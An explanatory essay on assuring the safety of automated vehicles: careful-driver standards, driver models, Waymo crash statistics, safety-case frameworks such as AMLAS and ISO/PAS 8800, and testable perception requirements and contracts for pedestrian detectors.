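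Choosing behaviours also assumes, as the government openly states, that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on this link in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It showed 6 of 14 behavioural competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. One system that failed most of the behavioural tests and crashed often cannot show whether a system that passed all 14 would crash rarely.

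Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard, because they thought careful driving was an unambitious target for machines that never tire. The government replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the international rules would delay vehicles that could save lives. This is a reasonable argument for careful driving as a minimum, although a minimum, like a maximum rate of harm, does not reward further improvement.

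The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a trade association for transport technology, backed the draft but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The Institute of the Motor Industry objected that the draft sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*). This matters for perception because a badly aligned camera can make a good detector perform badly. MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, and the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that the rules would include monitoring of vehicles in use. The government does not appear to have published its response by early December. In June, the minister then responsible told Parliament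 that the final statement would come before it for approval in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*).

### Building a careful driver from reaction times

ITS UK's request reflects the most common complaint about the standard, that it is vague. Two examiners may disagree about whether a shuttle should have slowed for a man waiting near the kerb. Participants in the government's workshops also often found "careful and competent" ambiguous.

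Engineers have modeled a careful driver as a set of equations. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains such a model for when another vehicle cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds. If this driver would have avoided the crash, the automated vehicle must avoid it too. Several of the values come from Japanese research, and the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association uses the same type of model in its safety evaluation framework.

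The UN model concerns vehicles on fast roads, but the same arithmetic shows what a model driver would demand of the shuttle. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), this driver travels

- 8.3 × 1.15 ≈ 9.6 metres before braking begins,
- about 4.5 metres while the braking builds up,
- about 2.4 metres under full braking,

and so stops in about 16.5 metres. The shuttle, which brakes half a second after detection at a gentler 4 m/s², needs 12.9 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 16.5 metres ahead, it can therefore match the model driver even if its detector takes 0.44 seconds to find her, or about four camera images. If she steps out 10 metres ahead, the model driver would hit her as well, and the shuttle would not fail the test by doing so.

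The result depends heavily on the model's settings. Without the 0.4 seconds allowed for judging the risk, the model driver would stop in 13.2 metres, and the detector would have to find the pedestrian in the first image.

Waymo uses a more elaborate model called NIEON, for a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, compare the company's software with this model in collision scenarios, counting both collisions and collisions that would cause injury. The model's response time comes from a statistical fit to human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

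response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time.

The ramp-up time is how long an ordinary situation takes to become one that clearly calls for action. People respond later when a car drifts towards them than when it swerves. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), once the model driver responds, the braking force rises at a constant rate up to a maximum, much as in the Japanese model. NIEON can also steer out of the way.

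Waymo makes the test stricter or easier by changing the intercept. It uses a smaller intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles, so the model driver reacts sooner to them. This is sensible, but it means that the careful driver is again defined by a number, which the manufacturer chooses. ETSC's objection to letting manufacturers set their own maximum rate of harm therefore applies here. A regulator can address it by setting the values itself, as the UN regulation does.

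Driver models resolve the standard's vagueness only for the scenarios that someone simulates. The standard's great advantage was that it also covered situations nobody had listed, and an authority still has to rely on human judgement for those. In practice, it probably needs equations for common conflicts and examiners or investigators for the rest.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo has published by far the most evidence on how a driverless fleet compares with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its vehicles had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

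| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 44 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

The intervals here are exact Poisson intervals calculated from the rounded counts. They treat the human rate as known exactly, so they account for chance variation in the counts but not for errors in the benchmark.

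Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its vehicles drive most. It raises the human figure for crashes with any injury because people fail to report about 32% of such crashes to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers. The data don't allow an adjustment for time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone.

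The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion in its own study of about 50 million driverless miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

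This is strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles are safer than the average driver in these cities. But the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not directly test the standard in the British Act. Under the draft's tenth principle, the comparison should be with British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in comparable places. Waymo's figures meet neither the condition on drivers nor the one on places. In October 2026, the London Assembly Transport Committee said it was unconvinced that American results would carry over to London's complex road network.

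Waymo says it doesn't publish a crash rate for careful drivers because calculating one requires both crash counts and miles driven. The police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive without crashing.

Waymo is probably safer than careful drivers too, unless careless driving explains nearly all serious crashes. Suppose that careless or impaired driving accounts for 60% of serious-injury crashes but only 10% of miles. Careful drivers then have 40% of the crashes on 90% of the miles, so their crash rate is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 44% of the average. Waymo's rate, at 5% of the average, would be about a ninth of theirs, or about a third at the upper end of the interval. Suppose instead that careless driving causes 90% of the crashes on 20% of the miles. Careful drivers' rate is then 12.5% of the average, and the interval no longer rules out that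 they are safer than Waymo.

### Failures that no human would make

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that a low average crash rate is not enough, because a machine may crash less often than people overall and still make mistakes that no competent person would make. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's software discarded information about which way an object had been moving. A human driver would remember that even while unsure whether the object was a bicycle or a car.

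This is a serious objection to positive risk balance, which lets a fleet make up for such a crash by avoiding others. It is a much weaker objection to the careful-driver standard, provided that the authority applies the standard to each situation. If the shuttle runs into a wheelchair user in plain view, it fails the standard however many drunk drivers it has replaced, which is the result Koopman wants.

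But the objection also applies to the driving test itself. An examiner can pass a learner after 40 minutes because the examiner already knows a great deal about people, such as that someone who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a yellow coat. The examiner can't assume this of a neural network, because its output can change sharply between two frames that look identical to a human, as in the example from Burton and colleagues. A shuttle could therefore drive faultlessly during the test and still have a weakness that no examiner would think to look for. Behavioural tests for machines need far more variety than a human driving test, and even then they sample only some of the conditions that matter to a network.

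One way to look for unfamiliar failures after deployment is to examine the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless vehicles and human drivers have, given that a crash occurred. The comparison needs no mileage data, so it can include every company that files crash reports with the US regulator, but it does not show how often crashes happen.

Waymo's figures show why that limit matters. Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's, even though Waymo had 48% fewer of them (88 against an expected 169). Their share is larger because other types of crash fell further, with crashes between vehicles at junctions down 96%. An unusual mix of crashes is a good reason to investigate, but establishing whether anyone is worse off requires crash rates.

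### Gains for some, losses for others

An overall improvement in safety can also hide an increased risk to one group, as with the wheelchair users in the shuttle example. Under the sixth principle of the British draft, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This wording allows an increase that ministers consider proportionate, and the draft doesn't define the groups.

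The worry has not come true so far for the groups that Waymo reports: pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all have far fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts. But police records and mileage data don't separate out pedestrians who use wheelchairs, carry umbrellas or are less than a metre tall, and a detector might well perform differently on them. Even if they did, seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles are too few to show much about such subgroups.

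The careful-driver standard is more useful here than the statistics, because an authority can directly test whether the shuttle meets it for each group. The authority can place a child-sized dummy, a wheelchair and a cyclist at the same distance from the shuttle, in the same light, and compare the shuttle's response with that of a model driver who brakes equally promptly for all three. The authority still has to choose which groups to test, which means anticipating whom the detector might miss.

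## The case for a reasoned safety argument in place of a single threshold

A maximum rate of harm and the careful-driver standard both judge a vehicle by its performance, without requiring the manufacturer to explain why it expects the detector to cope with untested conditions. A safety case requires this explanation, and in it the developer states its claims about the system, argues for each one and admits where the argument is weak. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ..." that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

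Suppose the shuttle's makers report that the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians. A detector with that score might miss people only in isolated images, which the planner can bridge, or it might miss a woman in a wheelchair for her entire crossing. To tell which, the town has to know who appeared in the test images, how far away they were, who labelled the images and whether the misses cluster. When neither the task nor the street is completely described, these details matter more than the score, and a pass mark gives the makers no reason to disclose them.

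Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying heavily on one measure tends to produce systems that pass the test but still behave in unintended ways. In *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, Gauerhof (2024) makes the related point that the best method on a research benchmark may still not be good enough, while one with a lower average may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

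ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), follows the same reasoning. Because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly, ISO considers it "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead sets out principles for each project to use in writing its own assurance argument.

### One claim, step by step

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, using a graphical notation called Goal Structuring Notation. A broad claim at the top splits into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. One claim about the shuttle's detector might look like this:

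| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector reports every pedestrian in the shuttle's path while she is still at least 13 metres away |
| Context | Mapped routes, up to 30 km/h, no snow |
| Argument | The claim makes the shuttle safe if it can stop in 13 metres, and the tests support the claim if the test data resemble the routes |
| Evidence | Braking tests, a review of the data, and 3,000 recorded approaches to pedestrians with no late detection |
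| Doubt | Wet leaves lengthen the stopping distance, and only 12 of the approaches involved a wheelchair user |

The engineers start with the distance of 13 metres, which depends on the shuttle slowing at 4 m/s². If wet leaves reduce its deceleration to 3 m/s², the shuttle needs nearly 16 metres to stop and could hit someone even if the detector satisfies the claim. The engineers then have to change the claim to 16 metres or lower the speed limit in autumn.

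They then check the recordings and find no failures in 3,000 approaches, so they can be 95% confident that the detector is late in fewer than 0.1% of approaches like these. They have only 12 approaches for wheelchair users, so at the same confidence the detector could be late in up to 22% of such approaches. The shuttle would pass an overall limit of 0.1%, but the safety case shows that there is hardly any evidence for wheelchair users.

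The engineers can respond by recording more wheelchair users or by making the shuttle drive more slowly where wheelchair users often cross. They can also narrow the claim to people on foot. But wheelchair users cross the routes too, so the narrower claim no longer supports the claim above it, that the shuttle is safe on those routes. This kind of gap is easier to spot in a tree of claims than in a list of test results.

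The safety argument must also show why its evidence can be trusted. If developers tuned the detector on the 3,000 approaches, its perfect score on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on others. Hawkins and colleagues therefore mark points in the tree where the developer must justify confidence in the data and the training process, and they require a separate set of verification data.

### What the frameworks require

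The three best-known frameworks differ mainly in how much of the vehicle they cover:

| Framework | Scope | What the developer must produce | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS, from the University of York | The learned component | Evidence and an argument for each of six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment | Version 1, February 2021 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI systems in road vehicles | An assurance argument, safety requirements, controlled datasets, tests, and periodic re-evaluation in operation | First edition, December 2024 |
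| UL 4600 | The whole autonomous product | A safety case covering essentially everything relevant to safety, including sensing and machine learning | Third edition, March 2023 |

AMLAS gives the most detailed help with the argument, since it supplies a template for each stage. However, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS's focus on development and the shortage of tools for managing the evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 covers operation more fully. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers who follow it derive their safety requirements partly from weaknesses they find during operation. For the shuttle, this would mean revising the requirements when a new kind of scooter appears on the route.

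UL, an American standards organisation, takes a broader approach. The first edition of UL 4600, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a safety case and gave developers long lists of prompts to remind them of matters they might forget. The third edition added autonomous lorries and was still the latest in mid-2026.

ISO also has a newer document for the complete driving system, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), which replaced a technical report from 2020. It describes a safety case for the ADS, includes a numerical acceptance criterion among its examples and applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving in an annex. ISO listed it for revision in December 2025, less than eight months after publication.

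A safety case can replace a single threshold, but it still needs thresholds, and someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. AMLAS takes acceptable-risk targets as an input. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for similarly assuming that someone has already turned the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the AI component.

### A complete safety case for a pedestrian detector

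*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) applies all six stages of AMLAS to the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car, and publishes the resulting safety case. SMIRK is designed for very easy conditions, a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case still required 34 separate items, from data specifications to test logs.

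The neural network alone failed one of its requirements, producing false alarms in 0.21% of verification images within 80 metres, against a limit of 0.1%. The team had planned for this with a safety cage, which includes a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. The cage cut false alarms to 0.015%, but it also rejected some real people, which raised misses within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. This was still below the 7% limit, and Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

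The detailed counts are less reassuring. The verification data contained three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. The cage caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the road worker. Each person appeared in the same scenarios, so about 29,000 images showed him at that range. The cage made SMIRK miss him in nearly 9% of them, above the 7% limit. SMIRK still passes because the limit applies to all pedestrians together. The training images contained nobody in work clothes, which probably explains the road worker's high miss rate. SMIRK also missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians.

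This is good evidence against relying on a single number. The 3.2% figure is correct, but it does not reveal a problem that would matter a great deal to a road crew. It is also evidence that a team can write a safety case and still miss such a problem. The team examined children separately as the "most troublesome" group, although the road worker fared much worse at close range once the cage was on.

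### When an assumption fails

In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues followed the life cycle of ISO/PAS 8800 with real cameras. Their system, developed at a Fraunhofer institute, must stop a robot arm when a person comes near. The safety requirement was fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

On a deliberately difficult test set, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%. The researchers then considered combining several images. If misses are independent, the chance of missing someone in nine images in a row is

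0.2518⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶,

which is below 10⁻⁵. But they state plainly that this works only if misses are independent, and their own examples suggest that they are not. The detector struggled with a person bending down to tie a shoe and with one hidden behind a box. Someone tying a shoe looks much the same in all nine images, so the true chance of nine misses could be close to the chance of one.

The units also don't match, because 4 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability per group of nine images and the limit is per hour. At ten images a second, there are 4,000 such groups an hour. If someone were in view throughout, the system would miss them for all nine images in a group at a rate of about 0.016 per hour, which is 1,600 times the limit, even if misses were independent.

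Kurzidem and colleagues responded to the weaknesses by using several cameras and adding conventional motion detection. Both measures are sensible, but motion detection won't find a person who keeps still. A report that gave only the final figure of 4 × 10⁻⁶ would look like a pass, whereas the full written argument lets readers see the assumption of independence and the examples that contradict it.

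### Numbers inside an argument

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, proposed a way to include such assumptions in the calculation. In one branch of their safety case, the developer argues that it has reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable, and in the other it shows that the component meets a numerical target.

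Their example is a network that recognises stop signs in Germany. The dangerous event is an unflagged failure: the network overlooks a sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. For illustration, they require the probability of this to stay below 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. If test results were the only consideration, the network could miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. But the network may also run outside the conditions it was tested for, so the basic formula is

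P(unsafe) ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out,

where p_test is the upper bound on the failure rate in testing and p_out is the probability of use outside the intended conditions. Nobody can test all such uses, so the formula assumes that the network always fails in them. Further terms give credit for warnings during operation and subtract an allowance for errors in the test labels. Each step changes the highest failure rate that the test may show:

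| Added to the calculation | Highest permitted p_test |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of uses fall outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 |
| The system flags at least 30% of its dangerous failures | 0.0021 |
| Satellite positioning detects nearly all use outside Germany | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% of test images have wrong labels | 0.0015 |

The calculation assumes that each wrong label hides a real failure, which is why wrong labels use up so much of the allowance. This assumption is cautious, and it gives developers a reason to check their labels. The weakest figure is probably the 0.05%, which depends partly on expert judgement. Without the positioning check, an estimate of 0.2% would use up the entire allowance, and no test result could meet the target. Kläs and colleagues recommend that systems also try to detect unfamiliar images in general, but they doubt that developers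 should count this detection in the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar images.

The proposal's contribution is its structure, and the target of 0.002 should not be mistaken for a safe level. At that rate, a fleet that passed 1,000 stop signs a day would overlook two of them without warning and drive through, unless something else in the vehicle, such as a map, made it stop.

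ISO/PAS 8800 was only a proposal in 2022. The published specification has a clause on the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, so the industry's guidance now includes both. Evidence on unflagged failures has also grown. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) attached a monitor to a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor checked a rule that required the detector to find any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult scenes, the detector broke the rule 31 times without giving a warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures.

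That is a much better result than the 30% in the stop-sign example, but 31 failures are a small sample. At the 99.99% confidence that Kläs and colleagues use, catching 29 of them shows only that the detection rate is at least about 63%. The scenes were also chosen for their difficulty, so the rate may not hold on ordinary streets. In both failures that the monitor missed, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover that kind of error. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that compares the network's label with the true one. The true label is available in a simulator but not on the street, so a shuttle would need another source of information to apply this rule.

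### Bias, thresholds and the quality of arguments

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they tend to look for evidence that supports it. The best-known warning is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. He thought a careful safety case would have revealed the danger.

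Defenders can reply that developers also interpret test scores in their own favour, and that a safety case at least gives outsiders an argument they can challenge. SMIRK supports this reply, since anyone can calculate the road worker's miss rate from the published counts. But the reply is much weaker if outsiders can't see the safety case, as when the shuttle's makers show it only to an assessor they have chosen and paid. An authority could instead pay a separate team to look for reasons the shuttle is unsafe, and require the makers to answer each one.

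Critics also worry that an assessor who has no threshold cannot reject a system, because the developer can answer every doubt with another paragraph and it is hard to point to the one that fails. Thresholds inside the argument largely solve this, as the network's failure to meet SMIRK's limit on false alarms shows. But developers may choose those thresholds themselves. Borg and colleagues took their 93% accuracy requirement from an illustrative example in AMLAS, then checked that it suited their simulated car. That is reasonable for a research demonstrator, but the makers of a real shuttle would be choosing their own pass mark, which ETSC objected to in the EU's rules. An outside authority therefore still needs to set at least the limits at the top of the argument.

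The quality of an argument is hard to grade, and some flaws survive even when a team works openly and carefully. One requirement for SMIRK is that, in 99% of five-image sequences, it misses a pedestrian at most once. The limit used in the paper's results is looser and allows 3% of sequences to fail. With the safety cage, 2.3% failed on the verification data, so SMIRK meets the looser limit but not the written requirement. Software could catch a mismatch like this by comparing each requirement with its test, but it could not judge whether 99% was the right figure.

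For questions of judgement, reviewers can at least estimate how much they have overlooked. Borg and colleagues had reviewers inspect the requirements and data specifications separately before they met, then used a technique called capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds ten flaws in the shuttle's safety case, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The estimated total is

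10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20.

The two reviewers have found 14 flaws between them, and about six remain, according to an estimate based on the overlap in their findings. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Reviewers with the same training tend to notice the same things, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. If neither reviewer knows that a detector can mistake a road worker for an unfamiliar object, the estimate will not include that flaw.

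## The case for writing requirements on what the network must see

The shuttle's safety case depends on the claim that its detector reports every pedestrian in the shuttle's path while they are still at least 13 metres away. Developers can build a detector to satisfy that claim, and testers can check it in a car park. They can't use a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for either purpose, because nobody can label an image with a death rate. "Drive like a careful human" doesn't help developers decide which images to train on either.

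Engineers also can't use a target for the whole vehicle to locate a fault. In the Tempe crash, the sensors picked the woman up in time, but the software misinterpreted their data. Separate requirements on detection, classification and tracking would have shown engineers which parts needed work.

People who can't fully define a pedestrian can still say how far away the shuttle needs to detect one. Developers can therefore write some useful requirements for perception, even if it may be "inherently unspecifiable" as a whole. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists what a useful specification for pedestrian detection might contain: the person's pose, extent, movement and activity, the clothing, lighting and obstructions that could affect detection, and limits on range, uncertainty and delay for each driving situation.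 Developers can test every item on such a list, even though the list will be incomplete.

Standards have mostly left this work to manufacturers. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found no common criterion for perceiving the environment "well enough". The draft of UL 4600 it reviewed, for instance, called for rates of missed and ghost objects but did not prescribe how to test for them. Aviation has the same need. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) argues that a safety assessment of the whole system must influence the choice of performance measures for a learned model.

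### From a rule for the car to a rule for the detector

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues start from the rule that the car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They turn this rule into three requirements for the detector. It must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away, miss each one in no more than one image in five, and place them within 50 centimetres of their true position.

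The 50 metres comes from braking. The car travels at up to 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and comfortably loses about 20 km/h per second (5.6 m/s²) on a damp road. At that rate it needs

16.7² / (2 × 5.6) ≈ 25 metres

to stop. The requirement is therefore more cautious than the stated braking rate demands, and leaves about 1.5 seconds for the car to confirm the detection and start braking.

"One image in five" is harder to interpret. If it applies to any five consecutive images, the detector can never miss the same person twice in a row. If it is an average over a ten-second approach at 30 images a second, the detector could miss them in 60 consecutive images, or for two seconds. This difference can determine whether the car stops. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracking software loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses,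 and five more lead to a crash. A requirement for that system would need to limit consecutive misses, regardless of the average miss rate.

Gauerhof and colleagues also write requirements for the training data, such as that it include partly hidden pedestrians and types of crossing found on British roads. All five of their completeness requirements specify a "sufficient range" of something, so someone still has to decide what is sufficient, for example whether twelve wheelchair users are enough.

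*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, reaches similar requirements but starts from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. After considering braking and how many images the planner needs, Hawkins requires the network to detect signs within 80 metres in 95% of images and to place them within 1.2 metres. For false alarms, he requires that, where there is no sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He presumably means that it must report no sign in more than 99% of these images, but a supplier could read the wording literally as allowing false alarms in up to 99% of them.

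### If people can still recognise it

A detector that finds people in clean images may miss them when frost forms on the camera. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image doesn't stop people from recognizing what is in it, it shouldn't stop the network either. This gives engineers a requirement they can test without defining what a pedestrian is.

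They first need a measure of how much an image has changed. The setting on an image editor won't do, because brightening a dark picture can make objects easier to see and brightening a pale one makes them harder to see. Hu and colleagues use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. They define the visual change as

Δ = 1 − VIF,

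which runs from 0 for no visible loss to 1 for a complete loss. The requirement is then

accuracy on altered images with Δ ≤ t ≥ accuracy on the original images,

where t is the largest change that people tolerate. A second version needs no correct labels. It compares the network's answers before and after a change, and requires them to agree as often as they do when the change is tiny.

To find t, the researchers showed pictures to about 2,000 people online for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each one contained a car. They tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise, with 1,000 altered images of each kind and five viewers per image. They set t at the value of Δ where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost, t was 0.84, but it fell to 0.61 on a second dataset with smaller, blurrier pictures. The shuttle's makers therefore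 couldn't use either figure and would have to repeat the experiment with pictures of pedestrians from their own cameras.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was very hard to pass. In their worked example, ResNet50, a widely used network, classified 99.5% of clean images correctly and did 0.45 percentage points worse on noisy ones. Scores varied so much between test batches of 50 images that, to pass, a network would have had to score about one point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, and ResNet50 could have scored at most half a point higher.

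The size of the drop in accuracy is more informative to a developer. Frost raised ResNet50's error rate from 0.43% to 0.93%, but it raised the error rate of one network tested on the smaller pictures from 0.5% to 5.9%.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the comparison to 14 kinds of change, 21 networks and 7,718 participants, who chose among 16 categories. They measured accuracy over the whole range from an untouched image to an unrecognisable one, and summarised it as

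index = 1 − (people's average lead over the network) / (people's average accuracy).

The index counts only the levels of damage where people do better than the network, so an index of 1 means that the network at least matches them at every level. No network matched people's accuracy over the full range, and the gap was largest for blur. The best networks beat people under very heavy noise, when almost nothing recognisable remained. Retraining on about 12,000 images raised a standard network's index for frost from 0.52 to 0.69, so developers can make progress towards the requirement. The networks tested date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may have closed more of the gap.

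Shen and colleagues also found that networks can respond differently to types of noise that affect people in much the same way. Testers can therefore reuse the human results across these types, but they have to test the network on each one.

*DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from classifying whole images to the harder task of object detection, which it separates into locating an object and then classifying it. Two detectors had the same average precision for people, 0.39, but differed in how well they met the human-based requirements. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for classifying, and the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. A shuttle that brakes for any solid object in its path might do better with the second detector, while one that has to predict where people will walk might do better with the first.

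Critics can object that a driver may not see a man in dark clothes on an unlit road, and that a car whose network only matches human vision could hit him too. Supporters can reply that the requirement is a minimum, and that makers can add lidar and a separate requirement for darkness. The experiments also gave people only a fifth of a second to look, much less than drivers usually get. People would probably tolerate more damage to the image if they could look for longer, so the thresholds are lenient.

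I think the more serious weakness is that the requirement is relative.

A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten in clean images can miss the same share in frosty ones and still comply. The method also covers only changes to the pixels of an existing image. SMIRK's trouble with the road worker came from his clothes, so adding artificial frost would not have revealed it. A human-vision requirement therefore needs to be paired with an absolute requirement, such as the 13 metres in the shuttle's safety case.

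### Errors that the controller can tolerate

A perception contract sets a bound on how wrong the perception system may be in each situation. Engineers start from the vehicle's controller and choose a bound that lets them prove the vehicle stays safe as long as the errors remain within it.

Suppose that the shuttle's detector never overestimates the distance to a person standing in the road by more than 2 metres. The shuttle needs 12.9 metres to stop and travels up to 0.8 metres between images. It must therefore begin its braking response when the reported distance is no less than

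12.9 + 0.8 + 2 = 15.7 metres.

If the makers set the trigger at 16 metres, the shuttle will stop in time. If fog increases the largest error to 5 metres, they can move the trigger to 19 metres or lower the speed. But if the detector leaves the person off the list, it breaks the contract whatever the trigger distance.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract M as a rule that assigns to each true state x of the vehicle and its surroundings a set of permitted outputs M(x). It must satisfy two conditions:

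- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the perception system's actual output lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its response leads to another state in the same safe set.

If both conditions hold, the vehicle stays safe at the next step, and so at every step after that. Engineers can prove correctness from the equations of motion, but they have to establish conformance by measurement because nobody has equations that predict a network's output on a foggy street.

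On the road, the vehicle doesn't know its true state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse, estimating for each output the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these states were real. They trained a second neural network to estimate these sets, using about 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving.

They tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator on a car that follows another car and stays in its lane. Three roads, three steering controllers and six kinds of weather gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. When two neural networks located the car ahead and the lane instead, it completed the nine scenarios in clear weather, but left its lane or hit the other car in all 45 with rain or fog. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the journeys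 by only 2.8% on average.

In the other 12, the true state fell outside the estimated set at some point, so the proof no longer applied. On data from outside the training set, the estimated set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At that rate, a shuttle processing ten images a second would breach its contract nearly once a second. Most breaches might be harmless, but the mathematical guarantee would cover very little of the journey.

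The steering controller also made a large difference. With the same perception networks, the correction rescued all 15 bad-weather scenarios under one controller but only six under another. An authority that approves a contract for one controller should therefore recheck the contract if the makers change the controller.

Contracts hold only where someone has measured the error, which is the usual objection to them. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) criticises earlier verification methods, including one that uses approximate models of perception, for ignoring the difference between the model and real data. This criticism is correct, and the 12 failures illustrate it. Test scores have the same limitation, but a contract makes its assumption easy to refute. One recorded error of 3 metres would disprove the shuttle's 2-metre bound, whereas one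 more missed pedestrian would barely change an average test score.

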